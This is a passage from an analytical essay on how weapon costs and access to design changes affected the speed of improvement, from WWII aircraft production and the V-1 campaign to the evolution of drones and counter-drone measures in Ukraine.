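From the three datasets together, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and general progress mattered about equally. Wright's figure of a 20 percent fall per doubling of experience seems too high for estimating the price of a weapon. It matches the labour data only before adjusting for the trend, labour is only part of cost, and aircraft factories were improving unusually fast. For the 523 munitions, whose data cover total costs, a doubling of experience lowered unit cost by only about 4 percent. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because they show no effect of experience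 if each branch is allowed its own trend.

Another doubt is whether officials sent orders to the plants that were already improving fastest. If so, those plants would have both the most experience and the lowest costs, even if experience did nothing to lower them. Lafond and colleagues accept that this could happen with individual firms, but argue that the government needed nearly every manufacturer it could find. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of the problem in the aircraft industry, which supplies most of the labour data. He therefore measured the demand on a bomber plant, for example, by the output of bombers at all the other plants in the country. The choice between bombers and fighters followed military strategy, so it depended little on any one plant's performance.

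A 1 percent increase in aircraft orders still raised productivity on this measure by about a third of a percent. Over the following year, the gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already working close to capacity. Managers in those plants moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to keep absenteeism down. The learning curve therefore looks less automatic than the formula suggests, because large orders lowered costs mainly where managers had no easier way to fill them.

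### Frozen designs and the price of changing them

Before the war, American manufacturers built most aircraft to each buyer's detailed specifications. That method could not produce the 50,000 planes President Roosevelt called for in May 1940, let alone the roughly 100,000 the industry built in 1944. As Ilzetzki describes, the Army Air Forces and the War Production Board agreed to buy standard models instead. Separate modification centres then adapted the finished aircraft for the service that had ordered them.

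Boeing had designed several versions of the B-17 bomber since 1934, but froze the design at the B-17E, when it had built only 134 of the 6,981 it would eventually produce. According to Lafond and colleagues, later versions differed mainly in small changes to fit new weapons. Ford had more trouble with the B-24 bomber at Willow Run, its enormous new plant in Michigan, and blamed design changes for part of the delay in reaching full production.

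The modification centres kept the assembly lines moving, but mechanics had to open up new aircraft and replace parts that other workers had just installed. The productivity figures exclude this work because manufacturers reported the hours that went into a standard aircraft before modification. The wartime learning curve therefore understates the labour needed to deliver an up-to-date aircraft.

A rough calculation shows why factories resisted changes to the whole design but could tolerate changes to part of it. Suppose the first copy of a weapon takes 1,000 hours of labour and b is 0.32. The 10,000th copy then takes about 52 hours. If the factory switches to an entirely new design and has to learn everything again, the first copy takes 1,000 hours and the 100th takes 229. If the change affects only a tenth of the work, the first altered copy takes about 147 hours and the 100th about 70.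 The evidence on the trend suggests that the loss is smaller still, because a new design can benefit from general progress that doesn't depend on experience with the old one.

Factories could also save up changes. American manufacturers built aircraft in numbered blocks and introduced a group of changes at the start of each block, instead of stopping the line for every one. The best interval between blocks depends on the cost of a stoppage and the cost of delaying useful changes. Suppose that a stoppage costs $1 million, that four useful changes arise each month, and that each costs $50,000 for each month of delay. If a new block begins every T months, the average change waits T/2 months, and the total monthly cost in millions of dollars is 1/T + 0.1T. This is lowest when T is about 3.2 months. If a stoppage costs only $10,000, the best interval falls to about ten days.

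This formula does not include the weapon's price. A workshop that assembles bought-in parts by hand can change its product every week or two. Expensive special tooling may make each copy very cheap, but it prevents a factory from changing its product that often. Mass production can therefore lower unit cost while lengthening the test cycle.

### The V-1 flying bomb

Germany's V-1 was the closest wartime equivalent of today's long-range one-way attack drone. It was a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine, an autopilot and a warhead of almost a ton. Gruen (1998), in *Preemptive Defense*, describes it as a stopgap, built from existing technology while engineers finished the V-2 ballistic missile. The National Interest's *Why London Refused to Be Broken by Hitler's 30,000 V-1 'Buzz Bombs'* gives its unit cost as 5,000 Reichsmarks, or $27,000 in 2019 dollars, and the V-2's as ten to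 twenty times as much. The price was low partly because of slave labour. Much of the production took place in the underground Mittelwerk factory, which had a workforce of 60,000 concentration camp prisoners, a third of whom died.

Early in the V-1's testing, Germany decided to mass-produce it. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* dates the first powered flight, which covered 1,000 yards, to Christmas Eve 1942. German leaders approved full production in May 1943. Two months later, a V-1 flew 152 miles and landed half a mile from its target, but the mass-produced version did much worse because manufacturing problems reduced its speed, accuracy and altitude. The biggest change before the campaign was to the launch sites. After Allied bombers wrecked most of the original ones, the Germans built simpler, better-hidden sites from prefabricated parts.

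The launch crews had little chance to practise. *The Flying Bomb*, part of the British official history, records that two-thirds of the sites had never fired a trial shot when the campaign began on 12 June 1944, and that the regiment's commander had too few dummy missiles to test the sites. His orders called for about 500 bombs that night, but the crews launched only ten. Five crashed almost at once, one vanished and four reached England. (Air University counts 19 launches but agrees that four arrived.) The Germans stopped to find out what had gone wrong and tried again three days later. By noon the next day they had fired 244 bombs at London, of which 45 crashed soon after launch.

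Germany built about 30,000 V-1s, half as many as it had planned, and fired 10,492 of them at Britain. About 2,420, or 23 percent, reached the London area and killed 6,184 civilians. Counting only the unit cost of the missiles fired, Germany spent about 22,000 Reichsmarks for each V-1 that reached London. A V-2 would have cost 50,000 to 100,000 Reichsmarks even if none had failed, and it carried slightly less explosive, so the V-1 was clearly better value.

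It was also extremely inaccurate, and its accuracy did not improve with use. Bombs launched from the ground missed their aiming point by an average of 7.9 miles in July and 11.4 miles in August. In 258 German test firings that autumn, only 31 percent of the bombs landed within the air force's generous limits for success, which were 30 km from the target at a range of 225 km, or 15 km at a range of 100 km.

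More than 10,000 firings did not give the Germans reliable data on where the bombs fell, because they had almost no reconnaissance aircraft over England and relied on spies whom the British had captured and turned. The British had these spies report that the bombs were flying too far, which encouraged the crews to shorten the range. The bombs landed on average four miles south-southeast of Tower Bridge, the main aiming point, but German plots based on the spies' reports put the average right on target, an error that more firings could not correct. A plot based on death notices in London newspapers was only a mile and a half out, until the authorities cut off that source as well.

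### What the V-1 cost each side

A wartime British study compared what the V-1 cost the Allies with what it cost Germany. Air University reports the study's results, which assume that Germany launched 8,000 bombs.

| Allied cost | Per unit of German spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing launch sites and related targets | 1.88 | 49% |
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 | 38% |
| Fighter interception | 0.30 | 8% |
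| Static defences | 0.16 | 4% |
| Total | 3.80 | |

The ratio of Allied to German costs, 3.8 to 1, is often cited as proof that the V-1 was a bargain. Air University suggests a ratio nearer 3 to 1 after including the defence of continental cities and all of Germany's spending. In either case, most of the Allied cost came from bombing and damage. Shooting down V-1s cost the Allies only 0.46 units for each unit Germany spent, so interception was cheap, unlike firing a Patriot missile at a Shahed.

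The bombing was so expensive because the Allies attacked the V-1 before it could fly, and with a very large force. Between December 1943 and 12 June 1944 they dropped 36,200 tons of bombs on the launch sites and lost 154 aircraft and 771 airmen. Air University counts another 73,000 tons dropped on V-weapon targets by September. Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* gives 81,000 tons for a slightly different period, or 3 percent of all the bombs the British and Americans dropped in the war. During eight days in June the US Eighth Air Force flew 2,149 heavy bomber sorties against the sites, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

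Much of this bombing was probably wasted. None of the original launch sites that the Allies bombed was ever used, but the Germans had already begun to replace them with simpler ones. German officers said after the war that bombing the simpler sites had made little difference. Attacks on storage depots seem to have worked better. Launches fell from about 100 a day to fewer than 70 after a raid on one depot in July, and by half after a week of heavy bombing in August, mostly of depots. The commanders of the British and American heavy bombers had wanted to attack the factories instead of the launch sites.

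In purely financial terms, the bombing was worth its cost only if it prevented damage worth at least 1.88. Damage without the bombing would therefore have had to reach at least 3.34, or 2.3 times the actual 1.46. It could have done so, since some historians think that air attacks delayed the start of the campaign by at least three months, and the main bombardment of London lasted only eleven weeks. But the V-1's serious technical problems would have caused some of the delay anyway.

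The Allies also bombed for reasons that had little to do with money. As Gruen explains, they did not know what the warheads contained and had to prepare for poison gas or worse, and British leaders were under great pressure to protect London. The cost of the bombing, the largest item in the ratio, therefore reflects these governments' fear as much as the weapon's merits. The ratio also leaves out how scarce each side's resources were. The Allies could spare the bombers, but Germany badly needed jet aircraft and anti-aircraft rockets, which Air University thinks would have been a better use of the same resources.

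### How the defenders learned faster

British commanders had expected the V-1 to fly at about 6,000 feet, but it flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light anti-aircraft guns and too low for crews to swing the heavy mobile guns round in time. They had also put the guns inland, in folds of the hills south of London, to protect their radar from German jamming that never came. In the first month, fighters accounted for most of the bombs destroyed, 883 of the first 1,192. Pilots who chased a bomb into the gun zone risked being shot down by their own side, and the two services began to blame each other.

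Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defences, often flew against the bombs himself. *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948) describes how he decided where to put the guns. On 13 July a member of his staff proposed moving them all to the coast, where the radar would have a clear view and fighters could operate both in front of the guns and behind them. Hill agreed that afternoon, without asking his superiors. When one of them suggested trying the plan on a short stretch of coast first, he replied that "half-measures would be worse than useless". The move involved 23,000 people, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July.

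Moving the guns to the coast made new equipment much more useful. Gunners were beginning to receive American SCR-584 radar sets, electrical predictors, which calculated where to aim, and shells with proximity fuzes, which explode when they pass close to a target. They could not safely fire these shells over inhabited country, but from the coast they could fire them out to sea. Air University rates the new fuze as about five times as effective as older ones, and Alexander cites an estimate of seven times against V-1s.

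At first the results got worse, because the number of bombs shot down by fighters fell by more than the number shot down by guns rose. In the six days after the move, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within range reached London. Hill had expected this, but a more cautious commander might have given up after a short trial. The gunners then improved every week. They had been destroying about 10 percent of the bombs they fired at, and over the next seven weeks, by Alexander's figures, the rate rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 percent. On 28 August the defences brought down 90 of 97 bombs, and four reached London.

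| Period | Launched | Seen by the defences | Shot down, as a share of those seen | Guns' share of bombs shot down | Reached London, as a share of those launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 42% | 21% | 29% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 59% | 54% | 23% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 (from aircraft) | 1,200 | 638 | 63% | 82% | 5.5% |
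| March 1945 (long-range version) | 275 | 125 | 73% | 96% | 4.7% |

These figures combine Hill's count of bombs seen and shot down with Alexander's count of launches. Alexander's table gives the total launched as 19,492, but that is a misprint, since its columns add up to 10,492. Most of the other disagreements come from dividing by different totals. Air University also mentions a success rate that rose from 48 to 84 percent, but this covers only bombs spotted over land. It gives two rates for March 1945 because the 91 bombs shot down that month were 72.8 percent of the 125 the defences saw and 33.1 percent of the 275 Germany launched.

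The rise from 42 to 59 percent understates how good the defences became, because the 59 percent figure averages the poor first week with the excellent last one. If bombs had kept getting through to London at the earlier rate, about 570 more would have arrived between mid-July and early September. At the campaign's average of 2.6 civilian deaths per bomb that reached London, those extra bombs would have killed roughly 1,500 people. The move to the coast doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the number of heavy guns rose by more than half in the same weeks and the crews were getting more practice.

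Firing thousands of nearly identical weapons gives the other side many chances to learn how to stop them, as happened with the V-1. About 100 of the bombs flew past each day on a straight course at a steady height and speed, and the defenders could see within minutes whether a new method had worked. They could also examine the wreckage, and an officer took some of it to Washington to support a request for more radar sets. Skylighters, a website about anti-aircraft veterans, reports that fighter pilots needed about 500 rounds to bring down a V-1 at first and 150 later in the summer.

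The Germans changed the V-1 too little and too late. They fitted cutters to the wings to cut barrage balloon cables, launched some of the bombs from aircraft to get round the guns, and in March 1945 introduced a version with a lighter wooden wing and a longer range. Very few of the air-launched bombs reached London. Much of this failure was due to their unreliability, since nearly half never came within sight of the defences. In a surprise attack on Manchester on Christmas Eve 1944, 30 bombs crossed an undefended coast, but only one hit the city. Hill thought more attacks from unexpected directions would have caused him real trouble.

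Increasing the V-1's speed might have been a more useful change, since only the fastest British fighters could catch it. According to *The Flying Bomb*, one of the German engineers later said that they could have fixed the fault that slowed it down fairly easily. In his account, the high command preferred a slow bomb because it drew guns and fighters away from Normandy. The defenders never had to test their methods against a faster bomb, because Allied armies overran the launch sites in France in early September.

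### The American copy

The US Army Air Forces copied the V-1 even faster than American engineers later copied the Shahed. In July 1944 an aircraft brought 2,500 pounds of salvaged parts from Britain to Wright Field in Ohio, and engineers there finished the first copy, the JB-2, within three weeks. Before the end of the month, the air force had ordered 1,000. Air University reports that the first launch, in October, failed, and that by early December only 2 of 10 attempts had succeeded. By June 1945, 128 of 164 had succeeded, including 82 percent of those since early December.

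Low cost made this persistence easier. A JB-2 cost $8,620, so 164 of them cost about $1.4 million. The air force was also testing the JB-10, an American design with the same type of engine. Each JB-10 cost $55,425 because its makers had built it to the standards of a piloted aircraft, so 164 would have cost about $9.1 million. The air force launched ten, judged two partly successful, and later cancelled the project. But the JB-2 also started from a design that already worked, so its low price was not the only reason it did better.

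Accuracy was much harder to improve than reliability, because repeated launches could show whether a booster rocket worked, but good guidance needed better technology. With a guidance system like the German one, the JB-2 missed by an average of more than eight miles at a range of 127 miles. Engineers added radio control and hoped to reduce the error to 1,000 yards at 100 miles. In 20 tests at 127 miles, the radio-controlled version missed by almost twelve miles. They got the average error down to a quarter of a mile at 100 miles only after the war.

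In January 1945 the head of the air force ordered 75,000 more JB-2s, but within weeks the War Department refused to mass-produce them. Although the missile was cheap to test, using it on that scale would have been very expensive. At $8,620 each, the missiles alone would have cost about $650 million, and planners put the whole programme at $1.5 billion. They also expected it to take up a quarter of Allied shipping to Europe and to cut the production of bombs by 17 percent and of field artillery by 25 percent. Industry had delivered about 1,385 JB-2s when production stopped in September 1945.

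### The Lightning Bug over Vietnam

The Ryan Lightning Bug, an American reconnaissance drone of the Vietnam War, changed much more often than the V-1 or the JB-2, although it was not a cheap, single-use weapon. Ryan Aeronautical developed it from the Firebee, a jet-powered target drone. Between 1964 and 1975 the US Air Force flew more than twenty versions on more than 3,400 missions over Vietnam and neighbouring countries. Some had longer wings to fly higher, others flew very low to take pictures from beneath the clouds, and a few served as decoys. In February 1966 a version fitted with electronic sensors transmitted the guidance and fuze signals of a Soviet-built SA-2 missile just before the missile destroyed it, which helped American engineers design countermeasures.

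The Air Force could keep revising the Lightning Bug because it found out what happened on each flight. Drones that survived came down by parachute with their film, and losses showed which heights and routes had become too dangerous. Each loss was expensive but killed no pilot. Ryan also built the drones in small batches, so a new version did not disrupt a production line set up for thousands of identical copies. The Lightning Bug made far fewer flights than the V-1 and had a much higher price, but it went through many more useful changes.

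## Small drones in Ukraine as a test of fast iteration

The armies fighting in Ukraine use small drones in enormous numbers, as Germany used the V-1, and find out what happened on many of the flights, as the United States did with the Lightning Bug. Since 2022 Ukraine and Russia have repeatedly changed their drones to get past each other's defences. Cheap weapons should be more likely to improve quickly in this war than anywhere else.

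It is hard to tell how much low prices speeded up change in this war, though, because they arrived together with wartime urgency, commercial parts, lenient rules and soldiers who could talk directly to designers, any of which could also have speeded it up. Both governments also keep most of their results secret, so outsiders rely on interviews, official announcements and captured wreckage. Some of the best field research comes from RUSI, a defence research institute in London. Watling and Reynolds (2025) based *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* on visits to Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025, and call it field notes rather than an academic study.

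### Jamming and the answers to it

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. The main responses to jamming have been to move the link to another frequency, replace it with a cable, or let the drone finish its flight without it. Defenders have also put up barriers that work against drones with or without a link.

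| Change | Who moved first | Time until the other side answered | Firmness of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | Ukraine | Unknown, but Russia had caught up by mid-2024 | Weak |
| Jamming of FPV drones | Unclear | Both sides bought many jammers in 2024 | Weak |
| New radio frequencies | Russia, in one case near Pokrovsk | Long enough for Russia to take several villages | One soldier's account, July 2024 |
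| Fibre-optic control | Russia | At least five months until wide Ukrainian use | Good for mass use, weak for first use |
| Terminal guidance | Unclear for FPV drones | Unknown | Weak, because outsiders cannot see the software |
| Nets and cages | Ukraine, around its guns, by August 2023 | Attackers mostly sent more drones | Fair |

Ukraine seems to have used FPV drones first, since Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes the Russians as followers. By June 2024 Russia was using them to lead some of its attacks. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites a press report of a Ukrainian unit that suffered 80 percent casualties from FPV drones in four days without seeing a Russian soldier. Jamming spread gradually, so it has no clear starting date. The Kyiv Independent reports only that both sides spent heavily on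 jammers, especially in 2024.

A jammer covers a limited range of frequencies, so a drone maker can escape it by switching to a frequency outside that range. Both sides have probably done this many times without announcing it. A Ukrainian soldier cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans described hundreds of Russian drone operators arriving at Pokrovsk with drones that used a frequency Ukrainian jammers did not cover, and attacking a weak unit before the Ukrainians could adapt.

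A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies, so it has no radio link and jammers cannot affect it. Ukrainian operators told Watling and Reynolds that the cable makes a drone fly worse, limits its range to about 10 km and can catch on obstacles. On 13 August 2024 a video circulated of a Russian fibre-optic drone hitting a pickup truck in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just invaded. SOFX, a military news site, reported that a Ukrainian drone unit had captured one and was studying it so that Ukraine could use the technology too. *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, dates extensive Russian use in Kursk to October and says that the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy began working on fibre-optic drones at the end of the year. Ukrainian forces were still not using them widely when Watling and Reynolds finished their fieldwork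 in January 2025.

Other accounts put the start earlier. The Association of Old Crows, an electronic warfare society, dates the first Russian use to spring 2024 and says Ukraine followed "shortly after", while UNITED24 Media mentions sporadic use as early as 2022. These dates can all be right if some refer to the first trials and others to mass use. But if somebody was flying fibre-optic drones in 2022, about two years passed before either army used them on a large scale. The principle was already known from the Cold War, when American anti-tank missiles trailed guidance wires. Cheap trials therefore can't have been needed to discover it, though they may have helped engineers make the cable work on a small drone.

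Terminal guidance is another way to counter jamming. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the version fitted to the Molniya, a cheap Russian plywood and foam drone. Once the operator has selected a target, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying what it is. It is hard to tell when such software came into use, because drones with and without it look much alike and makers exaggerate. ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, has credited its Lancet drone with hitting a fast naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told Bondar's institute, CSIS, that a human had probably steered it to the end.

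Wreckage gives firmer dates for design changes. The V2U, a more autonomous Russian drone, still carried a mobile-network modem when Ukraine intercepted examples in June and July 2025. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so the designers had removed the link within about five months.

Nets and cages came before most of these changes. Ukrainian gunners were putting nets around their guns by August 2023 to stop Lancet drones, and by spring 2024 they were using several layers. Engineers also prepared steel nets and cages for defensive positions near the front. Unlike jammers, these work against every kind of drone, and new software doesn't help a drone get through them. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), attackers usually respond by launching several drones at each protected vehicle. Low prices make this easier, whether or not the drones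 improve.

### How results reach designers

In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026), Catarina Buchatskiy and Viktoriia Honcharuk of the Snake Island Institute, a defence analysis centre in Kyiv, describe the shortest route from a drone failure to a fix. A platoon commander films the failure, sends the 15-second video to the manufacturer through a messaging app and, in ideal conditions, receives a software patch or a modified part within days. Some companies send engineers to the front, and some brigades have their own laboratories. The 3rd Assault Brigade's laboratory built Pavuk, a drone that can fly more than 50 km, and a company later mass-produced it.

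Other manufacturers are much slower. Companies that sell mainly to Western governments tend to build in batches, keep each batch's design unchanged for months, and test with their own pilots on their own ranges. Their drones may be just as cheap, but the companies can't address users' complaints until the next batch.

Ukraine has so many drone producers that most can work in small batches. The Australian Army Research Centre counts more than 500 companies making 4.5 million FPV drones a year in 2025. That averages about 9,000 a year per company, or 170 a week, so an average company that changed its design every week would build only about 170 drones of each variant. The largest producers make far more and will find weekly changes harder, but few of them need to freeze a design as the wartime bomber plants did.

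According to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, private companies in Ukraine develop the first versions of a drone with their own money, and the military usually sees it only when there is a working prototype to test. The companies therefore pay for most of the early failures.

Since August 2025 units have also been able to order equipment through Brave1 Market, an online marketplace run by a government agency, using points they earn in combat. A unit uploads evidence of a hit to DELTA, the army's digital battlefield system, and Brave1 verifies it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos. The unit then chooses a product, and the state pays the manufacturer. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, units may order FPV drones that have not yet gone through official codification, so manufacturers can sell a new variant before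 that process is complete.

The marketplace began with about 150 models and grew quickly. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 800 products and total orders of 33 billion hryvnias in under a year. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's public affairs school, adds that more than 1,500 units can buy equipment and that soldiers order and review it on their own phones. American secrecy rules would not allow soldiers to use their own phones this way.

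The ministry uses the results to decide what to buy centrally, and describes them as objective data on how well each product performs. There should be enough data to tell a 40 percent hit rate from a 30 percent one, which takes about 350 flights of each product. Half a million drones spread evenly over 800 products would be 625 of each. The orders are certainly not spread evenly, and some products are not drones, but the popular models must have flown far more than 350 times.

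The quality of the data is a bigger problem than the quantity. Points record only successes, so the ministry has to learn from its other systems how many drones failed. It also has to distinguish the quality of a drone from the skill of its pilot. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that units earned 914,101 points in one month and that a single special forces centre earned 11 percent of them. A drone that the best crews prefer will get excellent results even if it is no better than the others. The ministry could correct for this by comparing two drones that the same crew flew in the same sector, but it has not published any such comparison.

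The points also influence which targets crews look for, and therefore what the data measure. By August 2025 a tank was worth 8 points and an enemy drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A drone that is excellent against tanks would look mediocre if crews were mostly hunting enemy drone pilots. The ministry has since added a multiplier for innovation, which should give crews a reason to try unfamiliar products.

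### Production, prices and hit rates

Sources agree that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year but differ on the exact number. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones from seven companies in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, a 900-fold increase. (The centre writes 900 percent, which must be a mistake.) Euromaidan Press (2026) gives a total of about four million drones for 2025, which is lower than the centre's figure for FPV drones alone, and a target of seven million for 2026. There is less data on Russian production, but European Security and Defence (2025) estimated in June 2025 that each side was making small drones in the low millions a year.

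Government orders give a rough check on drone prices. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025) reports orders for 22,000 items in the marketplace's first weeks, an average of about 45,000 hryvnias ($1,100) each. That average includes jammers and larger bomber and reconnaissance drones, so it is consistent with FPV drones costing a few hundred dollars.

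Watling and Reynolds found in the winter of 2024–25 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. If 20 to 40 percent reach their targets and at most half of those destroy the vehicle, destroying one takes at least five to ten drones, or $2,500 to $5,000 at $500 each. The drones were much more effective against infantry.

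Even so, small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, partly because Ukraine was short of artillery. One brigade had four working howitzers for 18 km of front, and officers across the brigades repeatedly told Watling and Reynolds that they needed more artillery. One officer said it took hours to immobilise a tank with FPV drones, whereas he had once fired five guided BONUS shells at a platoon of tanks and knocked out three within two minutes.

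In May 2026 Small Wars Journal put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent, again with large differences between units. Both ranges are estimates from Ukrainian sources that may define success differently, so the higher upper limit is weak evidence of improvement. After more than a year of constant changes, the typical FPV drone still missed at least half the time.

The changes may still have helped, because Russian defences were improving too. A drone from 2024 would probably have done much worse in 2026. Hit rates in combat measure the difference between the two sides' progress, so they can stay flat while both sides learn quickly. Flying old and new variants against the same defences would show how much the drones had improved, but nobody has published such a test.

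Videos are an unreliable record of how well FPV drones work. European Security and Defence points out that the drones are unusually good at filming their own successes, which makes them look more effective than they are. When a radio-controlled drone loses its signal, it also stops sending video, so designers have the least information about the failures they most need to understand.

### Claims of change within weeks

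Writers on the war often say that its weapons change every few weeks. The claims refer to several different periods.

The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), from an Australian policy institute, gives the most precise figures for how long a new technology lasted before being replaced: about seven months in 2022, five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. It gives no source or method for these numbers. CFR, an American think tank, quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay saying products could go from prototype to the front "within weeks". Defense Daily's figure of 48 to 72 hours for an update is a rule for armies to follow. The marketplace figures are firmer, and the earliest comes from Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*, a government page.

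| Claim | What the period covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days (Digital State UA) | Delivery of the first marketplace order | One recorded order |
| 10 days (Ministry of Digital Transformation) | Average delivery, August 2025 | Government figure |
| At most 7 days (Columbia SIPA) | Average delivery, 2026 | Probably order records |
| Days (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk) | Fixing a fault, in ideal conditions | Interview |
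| 48–72 hours (Defense Daily) | Sending out an update | Recommendation |
| Weeks (Defense.info) | Copying an opponent's hardware | Assertion |
| Weeks (CFR) | Prototype to front line | Quotation from an essay |
| 4–6 weeks (The Strategist) | Service life of a technology | No source given |

Three of these eight claims seem to be based on records, and all three give the time taken to deliver a finished product rather than the length of a full test cycle.

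The changes with the clearest dates took longer. Ukraine needed at least five months to match Russia's fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and Russia took between three and five months to remove the modem from the V2U. Fibre-optic drones also don't fit a service life of four to six weeks. In February 2026, eighteen months after they first appeared in large numbers, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) still called them one of the most striking recent developments.

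These examples are not typical either, because outsiders notice large hardware changes, which take months, but rarely notice a new radio setting, which might take an afternoon. Most plausibly, software and small parts often change within days or weeks, at least at companies with engineers near the front, while a new way of controlling a drone takes much longer to spread through an army. That spread includes building factories and training pilots, which cheap tests do not speed up.

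Official approval can add delay. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies technology to the army, told The Strategist that her organisation invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023 and then waited nine months for certification, even though it had written the criteria itself.

### Why jammed shells improved more slowly

Expensive weapons also faced jamming in the same war, which helps to separate the effect of price from the effect of urgency. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article from *The Economist*, reports that the Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, worked very well until March 2023, when weeks went by without a successful hit. Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post put the hit rate below 10 percent within months, down from more than 50 percent early that year, according to TurDef's summary of the same report. Ukraine stopped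 using the shell before the end of 2023.

GMLRS, a longer-range guided rocket, declined more gradually. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that the Ukrainian armed forces gave to RUSI.

| Weapon | Earlier hit rate | Later hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50% in early 2023 | Under 10% within months |
| GMLRS rocket | Nearly 70% in 2022, about 30% in 2023–24 | Often about 8% in 2025 |
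| FPV drone | 20–40% in winter 2024–25 | 20–50% in 2026 |

The table supports the case for cheap weapons less than it first appears to, because the cost of testing cannot explain much of why the drones did fairly well while the expensive weapons failed. A repair that raised the Excalibur's hit rate from 10 percent back to 50 percent would have been a large enough improvement to detect with about 20 firings of each version. At roughly $100,000 a shell, those 40 firings would cost $4 million, which is little compared with the value of making a whole stock of ammunition work again. Ukrainian gunners were already firing the old version in combat, so half of the data would have been free.

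The greater obstacle was that Ukraine could not change the Excalibur shell. According to Defence Blog, officials in Kyiv had to ask the Pentagon to obtain upgrades from the manufacturers. A Ukrainian drone maker, by contrast, could alter its own product after a phone call from a pilot. The gunners who used the Excalibur needed changes just as urgently, but they had no access to its software, and the people who did worked under another government's procurement system.

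Two other comparisons also suggest that access matters more than price. Cheap drones improve slowly when their makers keep the design of a batch fixed for months. The Lancet costs around $50,000, about a hundred times as much as an FPV drone, but it improved considerably while Russia was using it. Early versions could fly 40 km. By late 2023 a Ukrainian spokesperson was reporting strikes at 70 km or more, and its Russian manufacturer, ZALA, had begun to automate the last part of the flight. Like Ukrainian drone companies, ZALA controls its own software and gets results from the front.

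The comparison with shells has weaknesses. The Excalibur is one design, whereas "FPV drones" are hundreds of designs that replace each other. Many FPV models may have failed as suddenly as the Excalibur did, but their failures would drop out of the average once crews switched to other models. Besides jamming GMLRS rockets, Russia learned to shoot them down, and Ukraine often lacked accurate coordinates for its targets. New software in the rocket would have solved neither of the last two problems. A shell is also harder to modify than a drone, which can take a different radio or a spool of cable.

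Price probably mattered later, when an army had to decide whether to keep using a weapon that often failed. At $100,000 a shell and a 10 percent hit rate, each Excalibur hit costs $1 million in shells. A $500 drone with a 20 percent hit rate costs $2,500 per hit. An army can afford to keep using a drone that usually fails and learn why, but it has a strong reason to withdraw an expensive shell, and it then stops getting that information. A low price therefore lets an army keep learning while a weapon performs badly, even if price isn't the reason each round of learning is fast.

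Cheap, mostly commercial parts also made it easier to enter the business, because small companies could finance their own prototypes. CFR reports that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war. Without those parts, pilots would have had far fewer companies to call. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, instead attributes Ukraine's success to existential pressure, decentralised authority and constant frontline testing. All of these probably mattered. But Ukraine's gunners were under the same pressure and tested at the same front, so the element they lacked was the authority to change the weapon.

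### Russia's way of scaling up

Russia adopted fewer designs and produced the successful ones in large numbers. Bondar traces this pattern in the Molniya drone, which volunteers and civilian engineers first built in garages, outside the official arms industry. The first reports of its use in combat appeared in May 2024. Once the drone had proved effective, the state paid for more manufacturing capacity and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of mass production. A second version with two engines doubled the range to about 80 km, and a third carried out reconnaissance through a satellite link.

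The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, and the reconnaissance version costs about $5,000. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 twin-engine Molniyas and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. By contrast, Kronshtadt, an established company that depended on state contracts, had promised swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that they reached the front. By August 2025 observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

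Russia also learned how to organise its pilots. Its Rubicon Centre develops new tactics and concentrates on finding Ukrainian drone crews and the equipment that protects them. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a report that Rubicon destroyed 70 percent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Ukraine's points system similarly prioritises killing pilots. Both armies seem to think a trained crew is harder to replace than a drone.

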